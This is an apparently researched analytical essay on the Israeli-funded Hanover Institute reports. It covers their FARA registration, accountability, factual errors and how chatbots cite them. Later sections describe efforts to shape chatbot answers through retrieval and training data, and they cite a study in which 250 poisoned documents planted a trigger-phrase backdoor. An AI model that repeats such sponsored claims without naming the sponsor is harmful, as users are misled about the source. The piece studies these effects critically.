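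Responsible Statecraft also reported that the institute's report on whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral cited a 2022 poll in which 47% of Israeli Jews thought so. A publicist in control of the report might have looked for a more flattering number. But publicists also know that a few concessions make a source more believable, and Piro advertises content designed around how language models judge credibility. A concession on a side issue is therefore weak evidence of who was in charge. A report that found against Israel on starvation or genocide would be much stronger evidence, but no news outlet has described one.

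### What Rosenberg and the ministry replied

Rosenberg's reply to Politico, which Novara Media repeated, defends the reports' accuracy but doesn't address their independence. It rather undermines that independence, because somebody hired to counter misinformation about Israel knows in advance which claims to challenge. Nothing in the reply suggests that Piro was also looking for misinformation that helps Israel.

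Critics have also disputed the reports' accuracy. Margaret DeReus, who runs the Institute for Middle East Understanding, a pro-Palestinian advocacy group, told 404 Media that Israel was funding "a disinformation and propaganda machine". "Disinformation" implies deliberate falsehood, which the published criticism of the reports doesn't establish. Most of the faults are in what the institute chose to include and how it framed the results. A report can be propaganda even when almost all its figures are correct, so DeReus could be right about the reports' purpose even if Rosenberg is right about the facts.

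Israel's Foreign Ministry denies running influence operations in the United States, according to The Guardian. That denial, read in its ordinary sense, is hard to reconcile with what Piro told the Justice Department. Piro ticked the box for political activities and wrote that its work might include "communications activities intended to influence the U.S. public".

The ministry may be using "influence operation" in a narrower sense. Technology companies and security researchers usually reserve the term for campaigns that conceal who is behind them, and a government could argue that a registered contractor with a notice on every page conceals nothing. It could also argue that Piro and Havas do the work and the ministry only pays for it, but that argument is weak because the July order describes the initiative as the ministry's own and gives the ministry a part in identifying its subjects.

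## What "accountability is not anonymous" amounts to

On its "about" page, the institute answers an obvious objection to unsigned reports, that readers have nobody to hold responsible for them. In the passage 404 Media quoted, the answer has four steps:

1. The notice at the foot of every page names the registrant "responsible for distributing" the material.
2. The Justice Department's public register names the same registrant.
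3. Each report is on file with the department.
4. Therefore "accountability for the material is not anonymous", although the researchers are.

Piro's name is on the filed pages and on the register. A count would show whether each report is on file. The conclusion is harder to assess because "accountability" can mean several things.

When a newspaper prints a false story, the company that owns it has legal responsibility for distributing the story and may have to pay damages. An editor has editorial responsibility for the story's accuracy and has to decide whether to print a correction. The reporter has personal responsibility for having written it and may lose readers' trust. A publisher can accept one of these responsibilities and avoid the others.

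The institute's argument shows only that someone is legally responsible for distributing the reports. That has some value because many propaganda websites name nobody or give a false name. On the U.S. Department of Justice forms, Piro gave an address on Fifth Avenue in Manhattan, and Rosenberg signed under penalty of perjury. But Rosenberg swore only to the contents of the forms, such as the client's name and the terms of the contract, and not to the accuracy of the reports.

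A person defamed by a report could also try to sue Piro. American courts traditionally hold a distributor liable only if it knew or should have known that the material was defamatory, so Piro might argue that it only passed on somebody else's text. The plaintiff could reply that Havas had hired Piro for editorial development and production. Suing Israel would be much harder, because foreign governments are largely immune from libel claims in American courts. Most mistakes about food aid or casualty counts don't defame anyone, so nobody could sue over them.

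### What FARA requires of Piro

A registrant has five main duties:

| Duty | What the law requires | Piro's position |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Register within ten days of becoming an agent, and before acting as one | Registered on 2 June 2026 |
| Label | Put a conspicuous notice on informational materials, naming the agent and the foreign principal | Notice at the foot of the filed reports |
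| Copies | File a copy within 48 hours of first distributing the material | Filings numbered up to 60 by 4 September |
| Records | Keep accounts, contracts and correspondence until three years after the registration ends | Open to officials but not to the public |
| Six-monthly statements | Report income, spending and activities | First one due around the new year |

Most of what a registrant files becomes public. According to the notice on the Justice Department's forms, anyone may inspect the documents, and the attorney general reports to Congress twice a year on who is registered and for whom. The State Department automatically receives a copy of everything except informational materials, which in Piro's file are the reports.

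The form for the six-monthly statement covers more than payments. In its *Supplemental Statement* (2026), another registrant reported that it had stopped working for Hikvision USA, the American branch of a Chinese camera maker, and had taken on the Misgav Institute for National Security and Zionist Strategy, an Israeli think tank. Misgav therefore appears in the public record as a foreign principal. Hanover's name appears on the material that Piro distributes, but Hanover is neither the client nor the agent in Piro's registration.

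The forms alone don't show that Piro violated the ten-day rule for registration. Piro gave 30 April as the date of its agreement with Havas, 33 days before it registered, which looks late. But the work order made its dates subject to "contract execution", so the companies may have concluded the agreement later than the date printed on it. Piro also told the department that it had done no registrable work before registering.

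### What FARA does not require

FARA does not require the Justice Department to check whether the material is true. The stamp on a filed report shows only when it arrived. On 7 August the department's system stamped filings 1 to 21 within 26 seconds, so nobody read them before they were stamped.

The Supreme Court treated this neutrality as a strength of the law in *Meese v. Keene* (1987), a case about three Canadian films. The law then used the term "political propaganda" for what it now calls informational materials. The court noted that the definition covered completely accurate advocacy as well as misleading advocacy, and that the law did not stop anyone from distributing either. It upheld the labelling system partly because readers and viewers could still judge the material for themselves. Registration under FARA therefore does not imply that a report is false, and filing a report does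 not give it official approval.

Deliberate lies may be an exception. FARA makes it a crime to wilfully make a false statement of material fact in a document filed with the attorney general. Read literally, this might cover a filed report as well as a registration form. It would not cover an honest mistake, a misleading emphasis or a badly chosen statistic.

The law also doesn't require named authors. Even the people who register individually don't have to list which texts they wrote. German law is stricter and requires websites with journalistic content to name a person responsible for that content and give an address. If the same rule had applied to Hanover, readers would know who answers for its reports, even if the researchers remained anonymous.

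FARA also does not give readers a right to a correction. It would be unfair to blame Piro, because American law is generally hostile to such rights. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from political candidates they had criticised. American newspapers correct their mistakes mainly because they choose to, and their readers can usually see that they do. A publisher's own corrections policy therefore matters more than anything in its FARA file.

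### Enforcement since 2025

A wilful violation of FARA can bring up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000, although the maximum for a missing or defective label is six months and $5,000. The attorney general can also ask a federal court to order an agent to comply. Readers can't sue under the act, so the value of Piro's legal responsibility depends heavily on whether the government is interested in enforcing the act.

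The government's interest in enforcing FARA has declined. On 5 February 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, limited criminal FARA charges to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She also disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force. The law firm Saul Ewing (2026) described reduced emphasis on FARA enforcement as the theme of 2025 and saw signs that enforcement was returning to its largely dormant state before 2016.

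The policy soon affected the prosecution of Texas congressman Henry Cuellar. The Politico newsletter *Checkmate goes global*, citing The New York Times, reported that Bondi's directive set off a struggle between political appointees and career prosecutors. The department's leadership kept the bribery charges against Cuellar but reversed a decision to proceed with the FARA prosecution.

Under this policy, a criminal case against Piro over its paperwork would be very unlikely, because a registered publicity firm that failed to file some copies would not resemble a spy. But Bondi left the duties in place and told the department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance. If copies were missing, the department would most likely send a letter asking for them. 404 Media, Gizmodo and The Jerusalem Post reported no response from the department to the Hanover case.

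Congress designed the law for print and broadcasting, and it fits websites awkwardly. POGO told Congress in 2017 that the statute doesn't define "informational materials", which leaves registrants unsure what to file. *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, a guide by the nonprofit law centre ICNL, lists a bill from the 2021–22 Congress that would have clarified how the labelling rules apply to online platforms. Congress didn't pass it. In January 2025, a month before Bondi's memo, the Justice Department proposed a definition of "informational materials" and new labelling rules.

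### Is each report on file?

The institute says Piro files every report, according to The Jerusalem Post. 404 Media wrote that Piro had uploaded copies of each article, but it didn't mention counting them. There is room for doubt, because The Guardian had counted 124 reports by 14 August, while the file names on the U.S. Department of Justice list had reached only 60 by 4 September.

| Date received | Filing numbers | Reports matched to filings |
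|---|---|---|
| 7 August | 1–25 | 13 |
| 11 August | 26–36 | 2 |
| 13 and 14 August | 37–38 | None |
| 23 August | 39–54 | None |
| 26 August to 4 September | 55–60 | None |

The list skips a few numbers, including 58. Those filings may still exist, because number 13, which contains the report on racial bias in chatbots, exists and is not on the list either.

The 15 matched filings each open with a different report, and none is known to contain a second one. If Piro continued to file one report at a time, at least 64 of the 124 were not on file by early September. If Piro had instead filed them all by then, the 24 filings from 13 August onward must contain the remaining 88, an average of between three and four each. The list doesn't include titles, so it isn't enough to tell which is true.

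The early filings look punctual. The Hanover Institute's *Does Israel's Government Promote a Jewish Supremacist Agenda?* (2026) is dated 7 August and reached the department at 6:13 that evening. The institute's *Was the Gaza Campaign Unrestrained Against an Undefended Population?* (2026) is dated 10 August and arrived at 4:14 the next afternoon. Even if the institute published it just after midnight on the 10th, Piro filed it within about 40 hours.

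Eleven of the matched reports are dated between 25 June and 7 July. They include the Hanover Institute's *What Is Zionism?* (2026), its companion *Are Zionism and Judaism the Same Thing?* (2026), and *Two National Counts of Antisemitism Differ Fivefold* (2026). Piro filed all of them on the evening of 7 August, so it met the 48-hour limit only if the institute first published them after the evening of 5 August. The institute probably did, since two news outlets date the first reports to 6 August.

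Another slightly awkward date for Piro is 30 July, which appears on a population growth report that the Hanover Institute links to at the end of its report on civilian harm. By then Piro was a registered agent and had the order for "fact-based" content. If the population report went online that day, Piro should have filed a copy by 1 August, but its first filing is from 7 August. But 30 July could instead be the day somebody finished writing the report. As POGO pointed out, the law doesn't require agents to state when they first distributed something, so even the Justice Department can't easily tell which filings are late.

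The 73 reports the institute released on 12 and 13 August are the main difficulty. The 48-hour limit for the last of them expired on 15 August. The department's list shows one set of informational materials on 13 August, one on 14 August and no more until 23 August.

Piro could still have met the deadline by combining reports. After uploading 36 files separately, somebody might reasonably have put the next 73 reports into two large files. The filed copy of the report on civilian harm has 16 pages, so at that length each combined file would have nearly 600 pages, which would be unwieldy but possible.

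The 16 filings of 23 August may contain some of the institute's reports, filed at least eight days late. They are unlikely to contain newer ones, because The Guardian found that the institute had published nothing since 14 August. They could instead be videos or other material from the larger April order. The gap in the dates is a good reason to open the files and count the titles, but it doesn't prove that Piro broke the filing rule. If Piro was late, that would not be unusual, since POGO found that agents rarely file informational materials on time.

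A missing copy would mainly damage the record, because a reader who remembers a different version of a report would have no stamped copy to compare with the current page. Piro would be just as easy to identify, because its name is on the website.

Even the stamped copies are incomplete evidence, because a static copy can't reproduce the interactive chart in the headline study. That chart is the best way to check the study, and it is available only while the institute keeps it online.

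### An error in the population figures

Two reports published four days apart show why editorial responsibility matters. The Hanover Institute's report on civilian harm, dated 6 August, gives Gaza's population as roughly 2.2 million before the war and about 2.13 million at the end of 2025. It calls this "a decline of about 10.6%", but the difference between those figures is only about 3%.

The institute wrote that one number in its source, a brief by the Palestinian Central Bureau of Statistics, was inconsistent with the others. But it left out the wrong number, the bureau's figure for how many people the population had fallen by.

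The Hanover Institute got it right in its report on war crimes, dated 10 August. It explains there that the bureau's two figures for the decline, about 254,000 people and 10.6%, both use a base of about 2.384 million, and that the 2.2 million is a different quantity and "is not the denominator of that percentage". So whoever or whatever produced the second report had understood the point that the first one got wrong.

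The mistake doesn't favour Israel, because it attaches a large percentage to a small fall in population. It looks like carelessness. An editor who read both reports would have corrected the first and added a dated note. The copy of the 6 August report that Piro filed on 7 August contains the error, but somebody may have fixed the web page later.

Another error had already survived the institute's 6 August update to the headline study's page, where the subheading muddles two percentages. The same line appears in the link to the study at the end of the civilian-harm report. A person or program evidently copied it without checking whether it made sense.

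A reader who spotted either mistake could write to the institute. The footer of the filed pages has links for "Contact" and "Mission & Standards", but none for corrections, and it names no editor. The reader could instead write to Piro, which the institute describes as responsible. But FARA doesn't oblige Piro to reply, investigate or change anything, and Piro met its duty by filing the report, even with the error in it.

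### Questions from journalists

Journalists have tried to get answers from nearly everyone involved. Havas, the institute, LaPam and the Israeli embassy did not respond to Politico, according to Politis. Neither Piro nor the institute replied to 404 Media. The Guardian contacted Piro, Havas and LaPam and wrote to the email address on the institute's website. The Jerusalem Post approached the same four, and neither newspaper printed a reply.

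Some of this silence means little. Gizmodo emailed the institute on the day it published its article, which is short notice for a small organisation, and companies under criticism often decline to comment. A publisher that ignores journalists might still answer a reader who politely points out a wrong percentage, but nobody has reported trying this with the institute.

Still, the silence weakens the institute's argument more than it would weaken an ordinary company's. The institute tells readers they don't need the researchers' names because the registrant is publicly responsible. Readers can then reasonably expect the registrant to answer questions about the reports, such as who checks them before publication. Piro has answered one outlet, and the published parts of that answer don't cover how the reports are checked.

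Rosenberg's statement to Politico deserves some credit, however. According to Politis, he described what Piro published as "accurate and factual information", vouching for it under his own name when FARA didn't require him to. Critics can quote him if a report turns out to be badly wrong. No other named person has come as close to accepting editorial responsibility, though he only gave a general assurance about the whole project and didn't commit to correcting particular reports.

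The institute has also changed its website in response to scrutiny at least once. After Politico's story, it added the page explaining its earlier claim to have no external funding. So somebody reads the criticism and has the authority to publish a reply, but their name is not on the page.

The institute openly declines to offer personal responsibility. If a language model drafted most of the text, some reports may have no author in the usual sense, and the person who approved them for publication made the most important judgement. Rosenberg or Piper, whose names are already public, could sign the reports as responsible editor.

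## Whether readers and chatbot users learn who is behind the reports

The institute's argument about accountability depends on the notice at the foot of every page, which FARA requires and Piro has supplied. Someone reading a report on the website can scroll down to the notice, but someone who asks a chatbot about Gaza may get the institute's figures without visiting the website or seeing the notice.

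### What a visitor sees

In the filed copy of the Hanover Institute's study of explainer videos, the notice is on the last of 14 pages, after the findings, charts, methods, frequently asked questions, source list and links to four other reports. It is in the footer, below the institute's description of its mission, a newsletter form and four menus, and just above the copyright line.

FARA requires a conspicuous notice, but this one is easy to miss, and Responsible Statecraft called it a "small disclaimer". Its wording is reasonably clear to anyone who reads it, since it includes the words "Israel Government Advertising Agency". However, it mentions only who distributes the material, so a reader could assume that the institute wrote the reports independently and that Israel only chose to distribute them.

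The "about" page is easier to find because the menu at the top of each report links to it. Gizmodo thought it didn't hide the institute's affiliations. According to AIthropology Lab, the funding page names Piro, Havas and LaPam. That page should be the easiest of the three to understand, but the institute added it only after Politico's story of 14 August. By then, all 124 reports The Guardian counted were online. The menus in the copies filed on 7 August have no link to a funding page.

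Visitors can find the sponsor with one click or by scrolling a long way down. But each report answers its question at the top, so a visitor can easily leave after the first paragraph, having seen the institute's name but not the sponsor's.

Human visitors may also be a small part of Hanover's audience. The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which republishes the opening of an investigation by the news outlet Drop Site, reports that most of the websites Clock Tower X created for Israel average a few hundred unique visitors a month. If Hanover's traffic is similar, far more people could see its claims through chatbots than on its website.

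### Signs that the website was meant for machines

The llms.txt file that 404 Media found is weaker evidence than it sounds. Common Crawl, which runs a public archive of the web, examined 584,107 such files in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) and found that about 68% came from templates. Website-building software often creates these files automatically, so many owners may not know they have one.

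The file probably did little for Hanover, either. AI companies don't have to make their software read it, and Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains in which 97% of the llms.txt files were never requested.

Hanover's first file contained only the stock text from Hai Tran's company, Res. The Guardian found that somebody later replaced it. The use of stock text looks more like an oversight during a hurried launch than a careful attempt to guide chatbots.

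The choice of Res is much better evidence, because the company specialises in getting its clients into chatbots' answers, which an ordinary website wouldn't require. Politis reported that a copy of Hanover's homepage was on Res's own website until Politico asked about it. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* goes further than Politico and states that Res built and operated the institute's website. The links in Novara Media's article are a small further clue. They show that the reports sit in a folder called "hanover" on the institute's own domain, which would be redundant on a website for one publisher but normal on a platform with many clients.

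Piro's advertising for "AI Story Optimization" supports the same conclusion. In the passages 404 Media quoted, Piro describes two audiences, "the engine that recommends you, and the person who believes it". It also offers to map the sources that language models use, including Reddit threads and YouTube transcripts, and to score each by its influence on chatbots' answers.

The institute's original studies use some of the same material. The explainer study uses YouTube transcripts, and the Rothschild study uses Reddit posts and ChatGPT's answers. This could be a coincidence, because anyone researching antisemitism online might use these sources. But somebody working on the reports must have known how to question a chatbot systematically, which is also how a marketing firm would check whether chatbots were citing its client.

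None of this proves what Israel ordered. Calcalist wrote that the filed documents describe the articles as material for AI systems, but other outlets noted that Piro's documents don't state that aim. Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, did state it in its contract, promising websites and content that would "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

### From a web search to an answer

A chatbot can pick up a report from its training text or from a live web search, which Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, call retrieval. Companies differ in the details of retrieval and rarely publish them, but the usual steps are these:

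1. The chatbot turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search index returns a list of pages, often with a title and a short extract from each.
3. Software opens some of the pages, removes menus and other clutter, and keeps the passages that best match the question.
4. The language model reads those passages and writes an answer.
5. The user sees the answer, usually with links to the sources.

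Hanover's notice is in the page footer and could be lost at almost any stage after the first. A search extract normally comes from the body of the page. Software that removes clutter may remove the whole footer. Even if the footer is kept, the notice is unlikely to be selected as a passage about starvation or genocide. A model that receives the notice may still leave it out of the answer. The user then sees a link to the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy", which sounds like a think tank, and would have to open the page and scroll to the bottom to find the notice.

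The notice would be much less likely to get lost if the institute put it in the opening paragraph. A sentence there such as "Israel's government funds this institute" would be next to the passage a chatbot is most likely to use. The chatbot would probably read the sentence, though it could still omit it from its answer.

Drop Site's tests of the Clock Tower X websites, which carry a similar notice at the bottom, suggest that chatbot users sometimes learn who is behind a site. Drop Site asked five chatbots for the latest news from Paxpoint, one of these websites. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini mentioned the Israeli connection, but Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot didn't.

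That was an easy test because the question named the website, which could prompt a chatbot to look up who runs it. Most people ask about a subject rather than a website. Democracy Now!'s *Trump’s Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) describes a more typical question from the same investigation, about whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's websites as its top source. Responsible Statecraft, summarizing the investigation, wrote that chatbots frequently cite these websites without identifying them as part of an Israeli operation.

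### Whether the academic style helps

Research partly supports Alice Lee's view that language models favour statistics and strong citations. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could raise its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to 40%.

Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein reached a different result the same year in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave models conflicting web pages on disputed questions. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

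The two results are compatible because one concerns how much of an answer comes from a page and the other concerns which side the answer takes. If Wan and colleagues are right, Hanover's headlines phrased as questions may influence a chatbot's answer more than its bibliographies. The bibliographies would matter more to a person who clicked on the link. Both studies tested models that companies have long since replaced, so they are only a rough guide to the chatbots of August 2026.

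### The chatbot tests

Four news outlets tested whether chatbots cited Hanover. The dates below are those of publication, and the tests may be a little older.

| Outlet | Date in 2026 | Chatbot | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 14 August | ChatGPT and Perplexity | Neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism | Both cited Hanover |
| The Jerusalem Post | About 17 August | Perplexity | "Is the IDF the most moral army?" | Relied heavily on Hanover |
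| The Jerusalem Post | About 17 August | Claude and Gemini | Similar test | Neither cited Hanover |
| The Jerusalem Post | About 17 August | Grok | Similar test | Used no sources |
| Novara Media | 21 August | ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity | Questions similar to Politico's | None cited Hanover |
| The Guardian | 26 August | ChatGPT | – | Linked to four Hanover reports, with a warning about the funding |

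Novara Media wrongly attributes Politico's tests to Piro. If the attribution were right, Israel's contractor would have been measuring its own success with chatbots, which nobody has shown. The AI Incident Database also lists citations by ChatGPT and Perplexity, but its entry is based on the news coverage, not on a separate test.

The positive results show that the reports reached chatbot users. ChatGPT cited them in two outlets' tests and Perplexity in two, with the first citation coming within eight days of the launch. Claude did not cite them in two outlets' tests, and Gemini did not in one. Grok cited no sources at all, so its result does not show whether it would choose Hanover.

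### Why the tests disagree

One likely reason is that the Jerusalem Post's question was worded almost the same as the title of a Hanover report, "Is the IDF the World's Most Moral Army?", so a search was likely to find it. But similar wording doesn't guarantee a citation. In April, Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas using language from one of Parscale's websites, and the answer cited none of his sites.

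A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question on the same day. Its sources may depend on the user's location, the model version and whether it searches the web.

ChatGPT's search was also changing around this time. Klonick and DiResta cite figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbots' sources. On 8 August, ChatGPT changed how it sends out search queries, and Reddit's share of its citations began to fall the same day. By 14–17 August the share had dropped from a steady 3.83% to an average of 0.52%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why, and the figures don't show what happened to Hanover. But a change that could nearly eliminate one of ChatGPT's main sources could easily cause tests from the following weeks to give conflicting results for a minor one.

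The press coverage may also have affected the results. Before 14 August, a search for the institute would have found little except its own website. Later searches could also find articles about Israel's role, which might lead a chatbot to avoid the reports or warn users about them. The warning that The Guardian saw could have come from those articles, the institute's funding page or the footer. If it came from the articles, a chatbot might give no warning about a sponsored website that no journalist had covered.

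A few questions also can't show how often a chatbot cites Hanover. Suppose it does so in a share p of its answers to relevant questions. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If chatbots cited Hanover in 20% of their answers, a test of five questions would find no citations about a third of the time. A tester would need 59 answers in a row without a citation to conclude with 95% confidence that the share was below 5%. A single citation would prove that chatbots sometimes cite Hanover, but not that they do so often.

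A citation doesn't show that Hanover changed the answer. Perplexity might cite a Hanover report for a World Bank figure that it would otherwise have taken from a newspaper. To measure the effect, researchers could ask several dozen questions many times each, with the institute's website blocked in half of the runs, and compare the answers. They should also record whether each answer names the Israeli government, which is as important to a user as the citation. The Jerusalem Post didn't report whether Perplexity named it.

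### Whether models learn from the reports

The citations in August almost certainly came from live searches. The first reports appeared on 6 August, too late for a company to collect them, train a model on them and release it before Politico's tests. According to Politis, Politico cautioned that the citations didn't prove that any model had been trained on the material.

Future models could still learn from the reports, and the notice would be even less likely to survive. Developers usually remove text that recurs across many web pages from their training data. This would include the notice, which is the same at the foot of every page, but the body of each report is different enough to remain. Even a model trained on the notice wouldn't normally store which page a claim came from. It could repeat Hanover's argument about court verdicts without a link, leaving the user no source to check.

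Common Crawl's archive is one of the main public sources of training text. The Guardian found that Hanover was not yet in the July index. Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) dates that crawl to 7–25 July, so Hanover's absence fits an August launch. The absence doesn't rule out a smaller website in June or July, because no crawl covers the whole web and a crawl can easily miss a new website with few links to it.

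The next crawl began the day after the first reports came out. It ran from 7 to 20 August, according to *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), and contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Hanover's site could be among those hosts or in a later monthly crawl. Anyone can look up the institute's domain in the public index, but none of the August or September coverage mentions a search of the August archive.

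Finding it there wouldn't settle whether models had learned from it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, looked for Russian and Chinese propaganda in Common Crawl and then tested Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B Base. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of an article to see whether it would reproduce the rest. It completed one article from the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from another Russian website, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

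How a website is built can matter more than how much it publishes. DFRLab found that many pages from a Chinese network were empty in Common Crawl's archive because their text loaded only after a browser ran a script, which Common Crawl's software doesn't do. Specialists in AI visibility would presumably avoid that mistake.

DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Changing a model's answers about Gaza is probably much harder, because its training data includes an enormous amount of text on the subject from every side. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Hanover's 124 reports could change those answers.

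### What AI companies have done

The articles by 404 Media, Gizmodo, The Jerusalem Post, Novara Media and Responsible Statecraft include no response from an AI company about Hanover. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI non-response re- AI tools allegedly hired to train ChatGPT* (2025) records that OpenAI also didn't answer a November 2025 request for comment about an earlier Israeli campaign.

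In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on 25 August, OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts used to promote the Russian operation's fictitious Israeli research institute. The company defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

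Hanover does disclose Israel's role in its footer, so OpenAI could reasonably put it in a different category. But the definition makes more sense for a website's visitors than for chatbot users, who may never see the footer. Banning accounts also wouldn't keep Hanover's reports out of ChatGPT's answers, because a publisher's pages can turn up in a search even if the publisher has no ChatGPT account.

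A company could block the website from its search results, as DFRLab notes in discussing Russian propaganda. This would be simple but would also hide the reports that are accurate and useful. A milder option would be to display the sponsor beside the link, much as YouTube has labelled videos from state-funded broadcasters since 2018. The Justice Department's register could help companies identify such websites, though not always quickly. Piro's June registration listed no websites, so a company would have had to find Hanover's name in the reports that Piro began filing on 7 August.
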